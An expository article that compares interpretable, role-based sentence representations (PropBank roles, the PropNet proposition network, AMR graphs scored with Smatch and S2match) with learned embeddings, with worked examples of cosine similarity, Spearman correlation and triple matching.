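# Interpretable Sentence Representations Built from Predicate-Argument Structure, Compared with Learned Embeddings

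## What is being compared: explicit structure, learned embeddings and similarity scores

In computational linguistics, a sentence representation is the form a program converts a sentence into so that it can compare the sentence with others, search for it or draw inferences from it. In *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning*, Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki (2024) call the two broad approaches syntax-based, where the sentence becomes a structure of labelled parts, and vector-based, where it becomes a list of numbers. A person can read the labelled parts and check them against the sentence, but can't interpret the numbers. But programs learn the numbers from very large amounts of text, and the numbers capture shades of word meaning that are hard to write down as rules.

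Both approaches try to model people's ability to work out a sentence's meaning from its words and how those words combine, which linguists call compositionality. Someone who understands "The dog bites the man" also understands "The man bites the dog", even if they have never heard of a man biting a dog.

### A sentence as a proposition

The predicate of a sentence is the word for the event or state, usually the verb, and its arguments are the participants. One predicate with its arguments makes a proposition, the smallest unit of a sentence that states something. The part each participant plays is its semantic role. "The dog bites the man" contains one proposition, which a linguist might write as *bite (agent: dog, patient: man)*, where the agent is the doer and the patient is the one affected. "The man bites the dog" uses the same words, but its proposition is *bite (agent: man, patient: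 dog)*.

Agent and patient are roles in the event a sentence describes, and they don't always match subject and object. In *The Proposition Bank*, Palmer, Gildea and Kingsbury (2005) compare "John broke the window" with "The window broke". The window is the object of the first sentence and the subject of the second, but in both it is the thing that breaks. Grammatical position alone doesn't capture this, so researchers have drawn up inventories of roles. Three of these inventories come up repeatedly in work on English.

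PropBank, described by Palmer and colleagues, adds role labels for every verb in a large body of *Wall Street Journal* text. The 2005 version covered over 3,300 verbs. Its designers numbered the roles separately for each verb because a universal set of roles is hard to define. Arg0 is generally the most agent-like participant and Arg1 the most patient-like, while the meanings of higher numbers vary from verb to verb. For "bite", the University of Colorado's *Predicate* page gives Arg0 as the biter and Arg1 as the entity bitten.

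VerbNet groups verbs that have the same sentence patterns and related meanings into classes, an idea taken from the linguist Beth Levin. All classes draw on one short list of named roles, such as Agent and Patient, with 23 roles in the extended version.

FrameNet groups words by the type of situation they describe, called a frame. "Fry", "bake" and "boil" all belong to a frame for applying heat, whose participants include a cook, the food, a container and a heating instrument. FrameNet has more than 1,000 frames.

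These inventories do not match exactly. The PropBank entry for "bite" points to two VerbNet classes, one in which the biter is an Agent and one in which the biter is an Experiencer. An annotator commented on the entry that membership of the Experiencer class is "very dubious". Role labels are human judgments, and because they are recorded, other people can dispute them.

A parser produces such structure automatically. A dependency parser links each word to the word it depends on, so it marks "dog" as the subject of "bites" and "man" as the object. A semantic role labeller then assigns the roles, or a designer writes rules that convert grammatical labels into roles. *PropNet* (Yang, 2025), a system that represents a sentence as a network of propositions, uses such rules. Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) represents the whole sentence as a graph of concepts linked by labelled roles. Its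 annotation relies heavily on PropBank's entries, according to the PropBank project page.

Most current parsers are neural networks, so readers usually can't see how a parser gets from a sentence to a structure, but they can check the structure it produces. For example, if a parser marks the man as the biter when he was the one bitten, a reader can see the mistake.

Role structure also leaves out a good deal. PropBank does not cover coreference (which person "he" stands for) or quantification (the difference between "every dog" and "some dog"). Fodor and colleagues point out that these frameworks typically treat words as undefined symbols. The record *bite (agent: dog, patient: man)* does not show that "dog" is closer in meaning to "hound" than to "bank", so that information has to come from a dictionary or from word vectors.

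### A sentence as a vector

An embedding of "The dog bites the man" might be a list of several hundred numbers that begins 0.021, −0.147, 0.332 (invented values). No position in the list stands for the dog or for biting.

The list is produced by a sentence encoder, which today is nearly always a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) describes the steps. The encoder splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its layers then compute a vector for each token and adjust it to the surrounding tokens, so "man" can have a different vector after "bites" than before it. Finally, pooling reduces the token vectors to one, most simply by averaging them. A given encoder produces vectors of the same length for all sentences. Among the open models whose dimensions Baidya gives, that length ranges from 384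 to 2,560 numbers. Engineers commonly train an encoder on pairs of texts, adjusting it so that the vectors of related texts move closer together and those of unrelated texts move apart.

An older method adds or averages one fixed vector per word, without adjusting it to context. This ignores word order, so "The dog bites the man" and "The man bites the dog" receive the same embedding. Multiplying the vectors number by number has the same defect. A tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the next, can preserve order, but the result grows exponentially with the number of words. Three words with 300 numbers each would need 27 million numbers. Transformers avoid both problems because they learn how to combine words. According to Fodor and colleagues, however, the rules of combination are not explicit anywhere, and the finished vector contains no separate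 record of each word.

To compare two embeddings, programs usually compute their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, and the products of their matching numbers add up to 12 + 12 = 24, so their cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the products cancel and the cosine is 0. The cosine runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the vectors' directions, so doubling every number in a vector doesn't change it.

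It is hard to know what a similarity score reflects, even though anyone can repeat the calculation. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) note in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that a high score might come from shared meaning, looser relatedness, or mainly from overlapping words.

### Scoring similarity against human judgment

Semantic textual similarity (STS) is the standard way to test a sentence representation directly. People rate how close two sentences are in meaning, a model scores the same pairs, and researchers measure how well the two sets of scores agree. For embeddings, the model's score is the cosine between the two sentence vectors. Explicit structures have no standard score like this, so their designer must decide how to compare two structures and how much each difference counts. If the resulting rule gives one number per pair, it can be tested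 the same way.

The best-known datasets grew out of SemEval, a series of competitions in computational semantics. Its STS tasks from 2012 to 2016 used a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (the same meaning). The English test sets that researchers usually report range from about 1,200 pairs for 2016 to 3,750 for 2014. The STS Benchmark (STS-B) has 8,628 pairs on the same scale, and Fodor and colleagues count five raters per pair. It reuses material from the yearly tasks, so good scores on both are not independent evidence. SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge) has about 10,000 pairs, each rated by ten people on a scale from 1 to 5.

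Many of the sentences are headlines, captions or forum posts, and some are poorly suited to parsing. Fodor and colleagues examined 50 of the forum sentences and found that 13 were fragments or had pronouns with nothing to refer to. In one portion drawn from news, 903 of 3,000 sentences had more than 20 words. Fodor and colleagues built their own dataset, STS3k, from 2,800 pairs of complete single-clause sentences, partly to avoid such material.

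The usual measure of agreement is Spearman correlation. It compares rankings instead of raw scores, so it works even though a human rating of 4 out of 5 and a cosine of 0.88 are on different scales. The table compares "The dog bites the man" with five other sentences, using invented scores.

| Compared with | Human rating | Human rank | Model cosine | Model rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
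| A dog is biting a man | 4.8 | 1 | 0.94 | 2 | 1 |
| The dog bites the postman | 3.6 | 2 | 0.88 | 3 | 1 |
| The dog chases the man | 2.6 | 3 | 0.80 | 4 | 1 |
| The man bites the dog | 1.6 | 4 | 0.97 | 1 | 9 |
| The bank raised its rates | 0.0 | 5 | 0.08 | 5 | 0 |

When there are no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the last column and n is the number of pairs. Here S is 12 and n is 5, which gives 1 − 72/120 = 0.4. Papers often report the correlation multiplied by 100, which here is 40.

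This imaginary model's only real mistake is to rank the role-swap pair, which has the same words in different roles, at the top. If that pair were in fourth place, the correlation would rise to 1, even though none of the cosines looks like a human rating. The example exaggerates the effect of this mistake because it has so few pairs. In a benchmark of several thousand pairs with hardly any role swaps, the same insensitivity to roles would barely change the score.

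### Interpretable by design and explained afterwards

A correlation measures a model's overall agreement with people but doesn't explain any single score. There are two quite different ways to get such an explanation.

A model is interpretable by design when a person can read the parts that produce its result. In a role-by-role comparison of the two biting sentences, the predicates match but the agents and patients differ. If the program computes its score from this list of matches and differences, the list explains the score. A post-hoc explanation comes from a second method, applied to a black box after it has produced its result. For embeddings, one family of these methods divides the cosine among pairs of words and reports, for instance, how much "dog" in one sentence and "dog" in the other contributed.

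Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case against relying on post-hoc explanation in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019). The paper defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to understand or proprietary. A commercial embedding model can easily be both. An explanation that matched the function everywhere would be the function itself, and the black box would be unnecessary, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user cannot tell which.

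An explanation can reproduce most of a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model made them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation that cites race could match most of the predictions even though the model doesn't use race.

This argument targets explanations that imitate a model's outputs, and it applies less well to methods that split up a similarity score. Opitz and colleagues describe one variant whose word-pair contributions must add up exactly to the score, but they also report that such methods have fundamental limits on their faithfulness. Rudin's objection to heat maps fits better. A heat map shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. Similarly, a large contribution from the pair "dog" and "dog" doesn't show whether the model represented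 which dog was biting and which was bitten.

Interpretability by design is also a matter of degree. Rudin describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to ones that are only lightly constrained. The 2023 article *No silver bullet* adds that an explanation a person reads off a simple model can be correct but full of redundant conditions, and recommends computing explanations rigorously even for such models.

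### The dispute over accuracy

The common view is that transparency reduces accuracy, because a model restricted to parts that people can read has less freedom to fit the data. The bag of words, a stock example in text similarity, represents a text by the words it contains. Every feature is readable, but "The dog bites the man" and "A hound sank its teeth into some guy" have no word in common, so the method finds no similarity between them. Opitz and colleagues give this failure on paraphrases as a reason why bag-of-words methods do relatively poorly on standard benchmarks. Outside language, the 2021 review *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* holds that intrinsically explainable algorithms cannot solve many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque.

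Rudin calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A well-known chart of this trade-off, from the US defence research agency DARPA, has no units on its axes and is not based on data. Rudin cites a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant gains. Rudin also cites a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences that predicted rearrest in one Florida county about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs. Interpretable models can be more accurate because analysts can see what is wrong and fix it. Rudin concedes that they take more expertise and more computation to build.

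It is an open question how far Rudin's claim applies to sentences. The claim is strongest for structured data with naturally meaningful features, such as ages and prior arrests, and a sentence is not in that form. A parser can turn it into named roles, but the argument then depends on whether the parser gets the roles right and whether they capture enough of what people use to judge meaning. They do not capture, for example, the closeness of "hound" to "dog". The New York example also suggests a more practical test. If Rudin is right, someone who reads through a role-based system's errors should be able to find their causes and raise the system's score.

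## PropNet: a sentence as a network of propositions

PropNet, which Yang published in February 2025, compares the propositions of two sentences to predict how people would rate their similarity. Yang calls it "purely white-box", meaning that every part can be inspected. Its benchmark scores are far below those of learned embeddings, but it uses the explicit approach at every step from sentence to similarity score.

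The system builds its network in four stages. Splitting cuts the sentence into propositions, parsing finds the participants in each one, representing turns each proposition into a small network, and merging joins the small networks. Yang's handwritten rules for these stages use the output of spaCy, an open-source Python library that tags parts of speech and parses dependencies.

### Splitting

The splitting rules depend on how many verbs a sentence has, counting linking verbs such as "is". A sentence with one verb or none is already a single proposition. If there are two verbs, the program looks for the verb of the subordinate clause, which spaCy marks with a label for the type of clause. In "She thinks this is a good idea", the program takes "is" and all the words that depend on it as one proposition, "this is a good idea". It replaces the clause with a placeholder, so the main proposition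 becomes "she thinks identifier_ccomp".

Yang has rules for eight types of clause. Five of these types can leave a placeholder, including "taking a bus" in "He goes to school by taking a bus". The other three, which include "playing a guitar" in "I am singing and playing a guitar", leave none. When a clause has no subject of its own, the program copies one from the main clause, so "she wants to dance" yields "she dance". This rule sometimes picks the wrong noun. In one of Yang's examples, a man gets his boat clean "to take it out on the water", and PropNet records the boat as the subject of "take".

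The program has separate rules for relative clauses. In "The book that I borrowed from the library is interesting", it replaces "that" with "book" and gets two propositions, "the book is interesting" and "I borrowed book from the library". Leaving out "that" doesn't change the sentence's meaning, but the program then has no word to replace, so the second proposition becomes "I borrowed from the library", with no object.

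When a sentence has three or more verbs, the program repeats the two-verb procedure, removing one proposition at a time. One of Yang's examples describes a man sitting in a chair, wearing a cloak and holding a stick. The program extracts one proposition for each verb, with the man as the subject of all three.

### Parsing

The next stage fills in eight dimensions for each proposition. Two more, attribute and part-of, describe the participants.

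| Dimension | What it records | What the main rule looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | The event | A verb | is **riding** a horse |
| Subject | The doer | The subject of an active verb | the **man** is riding |
| Object | The thing acted on | A direct object, or the subject of a passive verb | riding a **horse** |
| Where | Place or time | "in", "on", "at", "during" and similar | sliding on the **snow** |
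| Auxiliary object | A tool or indirect participant | "with", "by", "about", "like", "as" | cutting with a **knife** |
| Goal | Aim or destination | "into", "to", "onto", "towards", "against" | pours oil into a **pot** |
| Reason | Cause or motive | "for", "due" | praised her for her **work** |
| Source | Starting point | "from" | learned it from her **friend** |
| Attribute | A quality of a participant | An adjective or noun before the participant | a **young** girl |
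| Part-of | The larger thing a participant belongs to | "of", or a possessive | the trunk of a **car** |

Yang sorted the prepositions using dictionary definitions and acknowledges that the result is coarse. In "shoot at an elephant", for example, the elephant becomes a Where. The code also contains smaller handwritten rules for unusual sentences.

These dimensions follow grammar more closely than they follow semantic roles. PropBank gives the window the same role in "John broke the window" and "The window broke". PropNet's main rules make it the Object of the first sentence and the Subject of the second. The rules treat the subject of a passive verb as an Object, so they correctly make the man the Object in "The man is bitten by the dog". But the word "by" makes the dog an Auxiliary object, which leaves the Subject empty. Unless one of the smaller rules corrects this, the active and passive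 versions of the sentence have different records.

### Representing

The third stage arranges the words in a network with six levels. For "A young man is playing an instrument in the garden", the levels are:

1. a node for this particular act of playing, which also points to the word "play"
2. the category *#action*
3. the role categories, such as *#subject*, *#object* and *#where*
4. nodes for this particular man, instrument and garden, each pointing to its word
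5. the categories *#attr* and *#part_of*
6. a node for the man's youth, pointing to the word "young".

Yang calls the categories "evolutionary" nodes, by analogy with inherited human nature, and the words "developmental" nodes, by analogy with what people learn from experience. The two connect only through "instance" nodes, each of which represents one particular thing or event, so a sentence about one dog chasing another can have two instance nodes that point to the word "dog". The program uses WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of how English words relate, to label each participant as a physical entity or a concept. A fourth type of node, the "stamp", groups everything that belongs to one action or one entity.

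If a sentence has no word for a role, the program fills the role with the default word *unknown*. In the garden sentence, the auxiliary object, goal, source and reason are all *unknown*.

### Merging

The last stage connects the propositions of a longer sentence, mainly in three ways. If two propositions share a subject, the program merges the subject's two nodes, so the cat that sits on sand and the cat that looks at the camera become one node. If the main proposition contains a placeholder, the program links the placeholder to the clause it replaced. A time node shows whether two actions happened together or which came first. For example, "The boy washes his hands before he has lunch" becomes two propositions joined by *#time_before*.

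These links make the network a fuller record of the sentence, but the similarity score doesn't use them. Yang judged that comparing whole networks would take too much computation, so the program compares propositions one pair at a time. None of the dimensions it compares records the order of events. If "before" in the sentence about the boy became "after", PropNet would extract the same two propositions. A reader could see the difference in the network, but the program would score the two sentences as identical.

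### Comparing two propositions

The comparison covers 24 dimensions. Twenty-one come from seven roles (subject, object, where, auxiliary object, goal, source and reason), each with three entries: the participant itself, its attributes and the larger thing it is part of. The other three are the action, the subject's location and the object's location.

For each dimension, the program looks up the word in both sentences and assigns a code: 0 for identical, 1 for similar and 2 for different. Identical words get 0 automatically. For other pairs of single words, the program asks Doubao, a commercial language model made by ByteDance, for a similarity score from 0 to 1. The prompt asks about verbs "from physical action perspective" and about other words "from semantic perspective". The program then converts the score to a code:

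- 0.7 or more: code 0
- at least 0.2 but below 0.7: code 1
- below 0.2: code 2.

The 24 codes, in order, form the difference vector. Yang illustrates it by comparing "The tall man is playing the delicate piano" with "The short man is playing the delicate guitar". In both sentences, "play" is the action, "man" is the subject and "delicate" is an attribute of the object.

| Dimension | First sentence | Second sentence | Code |
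|---|---|---|---|
| Action | play | play | 0 |
| Subject | man | man | 0 |
| Subject's attribute | tall | short | 2 |
| Subject's part-of | unknown | unknown | 0 |
| Subject's location | unknown | unknown | 0 |
| Object | piano | guitar | 1 |
| Object's attribute | delicate | delicate | 0 |
| The other 17 dimensions | unknown | unknown | 0 |

The difference vector is therefore (0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, …, 0). Anyone who knows the order of the dimensions can see from it that the men have different attributes and the instruments are similar. A later step sets the weight of each code, so the larger code for height doesn't mean that height matters more than the instrument.

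When a role holds two words in each sentence, the program counts the shared words, adds Doubao's score for the remaining pair and divides by two. For "apple, banana" and "apple, orange", Doubao gives banana and orange a score of 0.2, so the result is (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, which becomes code 1. Lists of equal length with more than two words each get code 3, and lists of different lengths get code 4. As Yang states the rule, two identical lists of three instruments would also get code 3.

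### What the codes leave out

If one sentence fills a role and the other doesn't, the code is 1, the same as for similar fillers such as a piano and a guitar. "I cut an onion with a knife" and "I cut an onion" therefore get a 1 for the missing knife, and the tree that later produces the score can't distinguish a missing filler from a similar one.

The system has no node for negation or for modal verbs such as "can" and "should", which Yang links to errors on forum sentences. Comparing "The dog bites the man" with "The dog does not bite the man" would produce 24 zeros, the same vector as comparing a sentence with itself. Differences in number can also disappear. Yang lists "The two dogs are running through the grass" and "Three dogs run in the snow" among pairs that differ only in where the action takes place.

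Role-swap pairs fare better because "The dog bites the man" and "The man bites the dog" have different words in both the subject and object positions. But the vector doesn't show that the same two words have changed places. It would be the same if the second sentence had two new participants with the same codes.

### Longer sentences

When sentences contain several propositions, the program first selects which ones to compare. If neither sentence in a pair has more than two verbs, it looks for propositions with the same subject and action. It compares "I like apple" with the second half of "She likes orange and I like banana", because both have the subject "I" and the action "like". The first half has no counterpart, so the program fills its 24 places with 2s. If both sentences have two propositions, the program pairs them up without filler.

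If either sentence has more than two verbs, the program keeps only the first four propositions of each, so a fifth has no effect on the score. It matches the two propositions, one from each sentence, that share the most words, sets them aside, and repeats until no remaining pair has a word in common. For example, "Three men are jumping off a wall" matches "three young men jump", one of three propositions in "Three young men run, jump, and kick off of a Coke machine". Of the full vector's 96 places, 24 hold codes for the matched propositions, 48 hold 2s for the two without a counterpart, and 24 hold zeros for the unused fourth position.

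This padding makes the comparison sensitive to phrasing. "A cat sitting on sand looks up at the camera" contains two propositions, but "A cat on sand looks up at the camera" contains only one. The two sentences mean nearly the same thing, yet the missing proposition adds twenty-four 2s to the vector, while a missing knife adds a single 1.

### From codes to a score

A decision tree converts the difference vector into a similarity score. The tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the code for the action is 1 or less, until it reaches an endpoint called a leaf. Yang trained it on sentence pairs with human ratings, using the Python library scikit-learn. At each step, the training procedure picks the question that best separates high ratings from low ones. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* gives the formula, which for this kind of tree averages the variance of the ratings on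 the two sides and weights each side by its size:

G = (n_left / n) × variance(left) + (n_right / n) × variance(right)

Suppose three pairs with the same action have ratings of 4.6, 4.2 and 3.8, and three with different actions have ratings of 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6. The variance of all six is about 2.67. A question about the action splits them into two groups that each have a variance of about 0.11, so G is also about 0.11. If the tree stops there, each leaf predicts the average rating of its training pairs, which is 4.2 for any new pair with the same action and 1.0 for any new pair with different actions.

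Yang trained two trees for each set of rating rules, one for pairs with at most two verbs in each sentence and one for longer pairs. The tree for shorter pairs takes 48 codes, so the program adds 24 zeros to a vector like the one for the piano and the guitar. Each leaf must contain at least 10 training pairs. The trees in scikit-learn treat the codes as quantities, so they treat code 4, which means only that two lists have different lengths, as greater than code 2, which means "different".

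The method almost guarantees tied scores, because pairs with the same difference vector must get the same score. I infer this from the design, since Yang doesn't report how many scores are tied. Yang lists pairs of captions that have a 2 for the object and no other difference. In one pair, a man plays soccer in one caption and the flute in the other, and people rated the pair 1.0. In another, a woman slices a potato in one caption and a carrot in the other, and the rating was 2.5. PropNet can't rank the second pair above the first, because Yang's selection rule means their vectors are the same.

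Second, pairs with different vectors can end up in the same leaf. STS-B has 5,749 training pairs, so with at least 10 in each leaf, the two trees have at most 574 leaves in total. PropNet scored 1,239 of the STS-B test pairs, so many of them must share a score. Tied pairs get the same rank in a Spearman correlation, so any order that people saw among them is lost. Exact ties are rare with embeddings because the cosine of two embeddings can take so many values.

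scikit-learn calls decision trees a "white box" model, and a reader can follow any one prediction from question to question. It also warns that small changes in the training data can produce a completely different tree. A clear path to a score is therefore weak evidence that people weigh the roles in the same way.

### The trained models inside PropNet

PropNet depends on two trained models whose workings a reader can't follow. One is spaCy, which supplies the grammatical analysis that PropNet's own readable rules start from. spaCy's *Linguistic Features* describes the labels in this analysis as a statistical model's predictions of what most likely applies in context. According to spaCy's *DependencyParser*, the parser builds its analysis one action at a time, choosing each action with weights learned from examples.

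Even low error rates add up over a sentence. In its developers' tests, spaCy's small English model gets both the link and its label right for about 89.9% of words, and its larger transformer model does so for 93.9%. Yang doesn't say which model PropNet uses. If errors were independent, the small model would analyse a ten-word sentence perfectly about 34% of the time, and the larger one about 53%. Real errors tend to cluster, and many don't affect the roles, so these figures only roughly indicate how often PropNet starts from a faulty analysis.

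The other trained model is Doubao, which judges word similarity. It meets both of Rudin's criteria for a black box because it is proprietary and too complicated for a person to understand. Some of its judgments are hard to explain. Its scores class "piano" and "guitar" as similar but "potato" and "carrot" as different, which requires a score below 0.2. The program also sends Doubao the words without their sentences, so Doubao can't distinguish a river bank from a bank that lends money. Yang leaves that problem to future work.

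The choice of language model could also affect the results. Yang set the thresholds of 0.7 and 0.2 by checking examples of Doubao's scores by hand, and a different model or version might need different ones. ByteDance has since released a new version (TechNode, *ByteDance releases Doubao Seed 2.0*, 2026), so a researcher who repeats the experiment may get different codes. Yang expects other models, such as ChatGPT or Llama, to work as well because the task is simple.

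Later research suggests that the choice of language model and the scale in the prompt may both matter. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared ratings of 766 words by 20 people and five language models, and found that GPT-3.5 matched the human pattern significantly less well than the other four models did. The study covered ten aspects of word meaning, which is a different task from scoring pairs for similarity. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tried scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 on several tasks, including STS-B, and found the closest agreement with people on the 0–5 scale. It did not test the 0–1 scale that PropNet uses.

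Calling PropNet "purely white-box" is therefore too strong, though it largely fits the narrower definition of interpretable by design. A reader can inspect the propositions, roles, word codes and path through the tree, but can't see why spaCy chose a label or why Doubao gave a score. PropNet uses Doubao only to give one number for each pair of words. A user could store those numbers in a table and correct the odd ones, for instance by changing the number for "potato" and "carrot" from 2 to 1. They would then need to retrain the tree, because its leaves average ratings grouped by the old codes.

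## Meaning graphs and role-by-role comparison

Other explicit methods follow semantic roles more closely than PropNet does, or compare words more finely than its few codes allow. Some start from Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) graphs and measure how much two graphs overlap. Role-by-role models average the word vectors for each semantic role and compare those averages directly.

### A sentence as an AMR graph

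In AMR's text notation, "The dog bites the man" looks like this:

```
(b / bite-01
   :ARG0 (d / dog)
   :ARG1 (m / man))
```

The variables b, d and m stand for this act of biting, this dog and this man. The slash means "is an instance of", and the word after it is a concept. The "-01" selects a PropBank sense of the verb, in which ARG0 is the biter and ARG1 is the one bitten. The sentence's graph has three nodes, with an arrow labelled ARG0 from the biting to the dog and another labelled ARG1 from the biting to the man.

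A variable can appear more than once, which lets one participant play a part in several events. In "The dog wants to bite the man", the dog is both the one who wants and the one who would bite:

```
(w / want-01
   :ARG0 (d / dog)
   :ARG1 (b / bite-01
      :ARG0 d
      :ARG1 (m / man)))
```

PropNet would split this sentence into two propositions, with a copy of the dog in each.

*Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation* (Mansouri, 2025) reports that AMR has nearly 100 general relations, such as time, location and manner, in addition to the PropBank roles. AMR also marks negation with a relation called polarity and expresses modal verbs as concepts, both of which PropNet lacks. Annotators have written AMR graphs for about 59,000 English sentences in the largest release, and developers train parsers on these graphs.

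AMR omits much of a sentence's form by design. "The man is bitten by the dog" has the same graph as "The dog bites the man", whereas PropNet's main rules produce different records for the two. Mansouri gives five phrasings of a boy's wish to be believed that all share one graph.

AMR ignores some distinctions that affect meaning. It gives "cat" and "cats" the same graph, and does the same for "John eats" and "John is eating". "Only John ate the apple" and "John only ate the apple" also share a graph, although the first implies that nobody else ate it. The graph for "He wants to go" doesn't show that the wanting is real while the going may never happen. AMR can also give different graphs to sentences that mean the same thing, such as "He was absent" and "He was not present".

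AMR also doesn't represent quantifier scope, so it can't record whether "Every dog bit a man" means that all the dogs bit the same man or that each bit a different one. *SETUP* (Markle, Gutierrez Bach and Wein, 2025) presents a parser for Uniform Meaning Representation, a newer notation that it says adds scope, tense, aspect and modality.

### Counting shared triples

The standard measure of agreement between two AMR graphs is Smatch, which Cai and Knight (*Smatch*, 2013) developed at the Information Sciences Institute (ISI) in California. ISI's *Evaluation Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR)* says it is for evaluating parsers and studying how well human annotators agree. Both uses compare two graphs of the same sentence. Researchers later used Smatch to compare graphs of different sentences, which is harder.

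Smatch breaks each graph into triples, the smallest statements it contains. "The dog bites the man" has five:

- b is an instance of bite-01
- d is an instance of dog
- m is an instance of man
- the ARG0 of b is d
- the ARG1 of b is m.

The variable names are arbitrary, so the program must first decide which variable in one graph corresponds to which in the other. This is the alignment, and each variable can have at most one partner. The program looks for the alignment with the most matching triples. If that number is M, the score is an F-score, which combines two proportions:

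precision = M / (number of triples in the first graph)

recall = M / (number of triples in the second graph)

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table compares the five triples with those of the role swap, "The man bites the dog", and a paraphrase, "The hound bites the fellow". It shows two possible alignments for the role swap. One pairs dog with dog and man with man, and the other pairs biter with biter and victim with victim.

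| Triple in "The dog bites the man" | Role swap, aligned by word | Role swap, aligned by role | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| b is bite-01 | match | match | match |
| d is dog | match | no match | no match |
| m is man | match | no match | no match |
| ARG0 of b is d | no match | match | match |
| ARG1 of b is m | no match | match | match |
| Matching triples | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each graph has five triples, and three match in every comparison, so precision, recall and F are all 3/5, or 0.6. The role swap would score 1 if only the words counted, so Smatch is sensitive to roles. But it treats "hound" as no closer to "dog" than "bank" is, so the paraphrase scores as low as the role swap. Mansouri works through a similar pair, "The dog chased the ball" and "The canine chased the toy", which also scores 0.6.

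The tie between the two alignments of the role swap shows a further weakness. In *SemBleu* (2019), Song and Gildea point out that Smatch checks the label on an edge but not the content of the nodes it connects. When the program aligns the sentences by role, it counts "the ARG0 of the biting" as a match even though one biter is a dog and the other a man. For the same reason, unrelated sentences with the same structure get a fairly high score. "The bank raises the rate" shares no concept with "The dog bites the man", but both role triples match, so the pair scores 2/5, or 0.4.

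Every triple also has the same weight. "The dog does not bite the man" adds a sixth triple, for the negation. All five original triples still match, so precision is 1, recall is 5/6 and F is about 0.91, even though the two sentences contradict each other.

### Finding the best alignment

Two graphs with three variables each have only six complete pairings, so a program can try them all. But the graphs in a standard AMR test set have 15 variables on average, and two graphs of that size have about 1.3 trillion complete pairings. Finding the best pairing is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the graphs.

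Smatch therefore searches for a good alignment by hill-climbing. The program starts from some alignment and scores every small change, such as swapping the partners of two variables. It makes the change that adds the most matching triples and repeats this until no single change helps. A better alignment may still exist, but reaching it would take two or more changes at once. Restarting from different random alignments makes this less likely, but it doesn't show how far the result is from the best score.

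*SMATCH++* (Opitz, 2023) tested how much this matters by comparing the hill-climber with integer linear programming, an exact method that can prove when it has found the best alignment. Across the output of six parsers, the exact method found 218,072 matching triples and the hill-climber found 217,716, or 99.8% as many. Using the exact method raised the parsers' scores by at most 0.3 points out of 100. It took about 98 seconds to compare 1,371 pairs of graphs, while the hill-climber took 50. Exact search is therefore usually practical for graphs of single sentences, even though the problem is hard in theory.

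The way annotators write a graph can affect the score more than the search does. AMR's guidelines let them express some relations either as an edge or as a node with its own edges. For example, they can connect a dog to a house with a location edge, or add a node for "being located" and connect it to both. Replacing the edge with a node is called reification. Opitz compared two versions of the same hand-made graphs, one with as many of these nodes as possible and one with as few as possible. The two versions had the same meanings, but their Smatch score was 73.8 out of 100. Converting both to one standard form raised the score to 100.

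Smatch++, Opitz's revised metric, includes that conversion and the exact search. It also scores individual aspects of meaning separately, by extracting the relevant part of each graph and comparing only those parts. Earlier work had done this for semantic roles, negation, named entities and coreference, among others, and Opitz adds cause, location, quantification and tense. "Tense" here covers expressions of time such as "at the end of the fourth century", since AMR does not record the tense of verbs.

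An aspect score depends on how much of the graph the program extracts. Given a cat named Bob and a cat named Lisa, the older method extracted only "cat" from each graph and gave their named entities a perfect score. Smatch++ includes the names and gives 0.5. Aspect scores can also show differences that are hard to see in the overall score. The negated sentence about the dog scores 0.91 overall, but a separate score for negation would show a mismatch. S3BERT, an embedding model, is trained on AMR metrics of this kind.

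### Partial credit for similar words

None of these changes helps with "hound" and "dog". For that, Opitz, Parcalabescu and Frank (2020), in *AMR Similarity Metrics from Principles*, proposed S2match, short for "soft semantic match". Smatch gives a pair of concept triples 1 if the concepts are identical and 0 otherwise. S2match gives them the cosine of the two concepts' word vectors, or 0 if the cosine is below a threshold (0.5 in the first experiments). The vectors come from GloVe, which has one fixed vector per word. Role triples must still match exactly. S2match then searches for the alignment with the highest total score.

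Suppose the cosine is 0.8 for "dog" and "hound", 0.7 for "man" and "fellow", and 0.3 for "dog" and "man" (invented values). The paraphrase now scores (1 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.90, correctly above the role swap, which stays at 0.60 because 0.3 is below the threshold and counts as zero.

The published example compares graphs for "The cat sprints", "The kitten runs" and "The giraffe sleeps". Smatch gives all three pairs 0.25, while S2match raises the cat and the kitten to 0.39 and leaves the other pairs where they were. (A hand count of the triples, with one match out of three, would give 1/3 instead of 0.25.)

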